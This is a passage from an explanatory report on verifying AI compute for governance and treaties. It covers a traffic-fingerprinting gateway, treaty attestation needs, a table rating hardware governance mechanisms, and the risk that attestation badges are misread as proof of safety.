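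The other approach is to monitor the data centre's network traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a gateway through which all traffic in and out must pass. The gateway hashes the traffic and sends only the hashes to the verifier, while the operator keeps the original data. When the verifier picks a hash, the operator sends the matching data to a secure facility, which reruns the computation and compares the results.

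Much of the design deals with hidden messages. An operator could smuggle out the results of a secret job by varying the timing of packets, or by choosing values for fields that are supposed to be random. The gateway therefore changes the timing and rewrites those fields, using random numbers that both sides help to generate. Passive splitters on the optical cables let each side watch what the other's equipment sends, so the two sides don't need a processor that both trust.

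The storage needed is manageable. The researchers estimate that each token sent to a customer carries about 200 bytes of packaging, so a site that sends a million tokens a second would produce 200 megabytes a second, or about 17 terabytes a day. They think a small engineering team could build a demonstration device in a few months.

Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that the gateway stops a secret job's results from leaving the building but doesn't directly prevent the job itself. A laboratory that trains and uses a model entirely inside the building might have little to send out. The design also depends on somebody guarding the building against extra cables and radios, and it can't reveal a data centre the verifier doesn't know about.

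### What treaty proposals expect of attestation

Governments negotiating limits on AI would face all these difficulties with a much more capable adversary. Baker and colleagues divide verification into four parts: confirming that declared models and outputs were produced as claimed, confirming that they have the required properties, accounting for all work in known data centres, and ruling out hidden data centres. They expect signed records from AI chips to help with the first three. For hidden data centres, chips would have to refuse forbidden work, or governments would have to rely on intelligence, satellite images, whistleblowers and interviews.

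They like on-chip evidence because it comes from inside the computation. Power meters and network taps allow only inferences about what a chip did, which leaves larger margins of error. But they doubt that the current and next generations of AI chips are secure enough, and fixing a hardware flaw could mean replacing millions of chips. They cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and related security features.

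A treaty between rivals would also undermine the assumption behind every quote, that the verifier trusts the chip's manufacturer. A customer in London can reasonably trust Intel or NVIDIA to certify its own chips. But a Chinese inspector might not accept an American manufacturer's signature as evidence about an American laboratory, and an American inspector would have the same objection to a Chinese chip. The gateway of Cankaya and colleagues avoids this objection, so it may be more useful for a treaty than a quote, even though it reveals less.

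*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms on a scale from currently deployable to speculative. Some are directly relevant to claims about weights and the machines that run them.

| Mechanism | What it could help establish | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
| TEE attestation of AI workloads | What a machine ran | Requires R&D |
| Counting operations on the chip | Whether declared work adds up | Requires R&D |
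| A registry of advanced chips | Who holds the hardware | Near-term |
| Locating chips by signal delay | Where the hardware is | Near-term |
| Power monitoring | Whether a large cluster is running | Deployable for coarse detection |
| Physical inspection | What is in the building | Currently deployable |

Ansari's rating for TEEs is partly out of date. It rests in part on the claim that confidential GPUs can't work together, but Pour Demain's test used eight, and others have run models on eight confidential B200s. The larger reason for the rating still holds. A quote that is good enough for a paying customer may not be secure against a government with physical access to the machines, and nobody has attested a training run across thousands of GPUs.

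Ansari cites an estimate that new hardware for on-chip counting would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to become sufficiently widespread. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that some research has to happen in sequence, so spending more money later can't speed it up. An agreement reached soon would therefore depend mainly on inspectors, power readings and people willing to talk.

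### Useful evidence or false confidence

Supporters of attestation don't usually claim that it can do all this. The grant proposal deliberately argues only that having one part of a public decision that outsiders can check is better than having none. *Attestable Audits* argues that regulators could enforce rules on models they aren't allowed to see, and that developers would pay for the audits. It also suggests that future laws might endorse such methods. McCann-Sayles and Verma think attestation belongs in oversight because an auditor and a laboratory can agree on a computation without trusting each other. Their company sells the technology, but the clean room does protect a laboratory's weights even if the auditor is careless, which a contract can't do.

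Some researchers worry that people will read more into a valid proof than it contains. Jin and colleagues, who built a proof system, say nobody should advertise it as proof of safety. Ansari cites the long series of attacks on Intel's SGX as a warning about relying on isolated hardware. Baker and colleagues think that, without a major effort, on-chip checks will probably have flaws that a determined state could exploit.

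The harm from misreading an attestation depends on the reader. An auditor who compares hashes and asks how many times the developer ran the test can learn a lot from attestation, but a customer often sees much less. Cohere's application, for example, puts a verification badge beside each encrypted deployment. The badge is accurate, and Cohere explains elsewhere on the same page that attested code "still has to be trustworthy", but a customer who sees only the badge may assume that somebody has checked the model.

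If a law required developers to serve only "attested" models, a developer could comply by publishing the hash of a model that nobody had tested. To prevent this, the law would have to name the test, the pass mark, who runs the test and who keeps the list of hashes.
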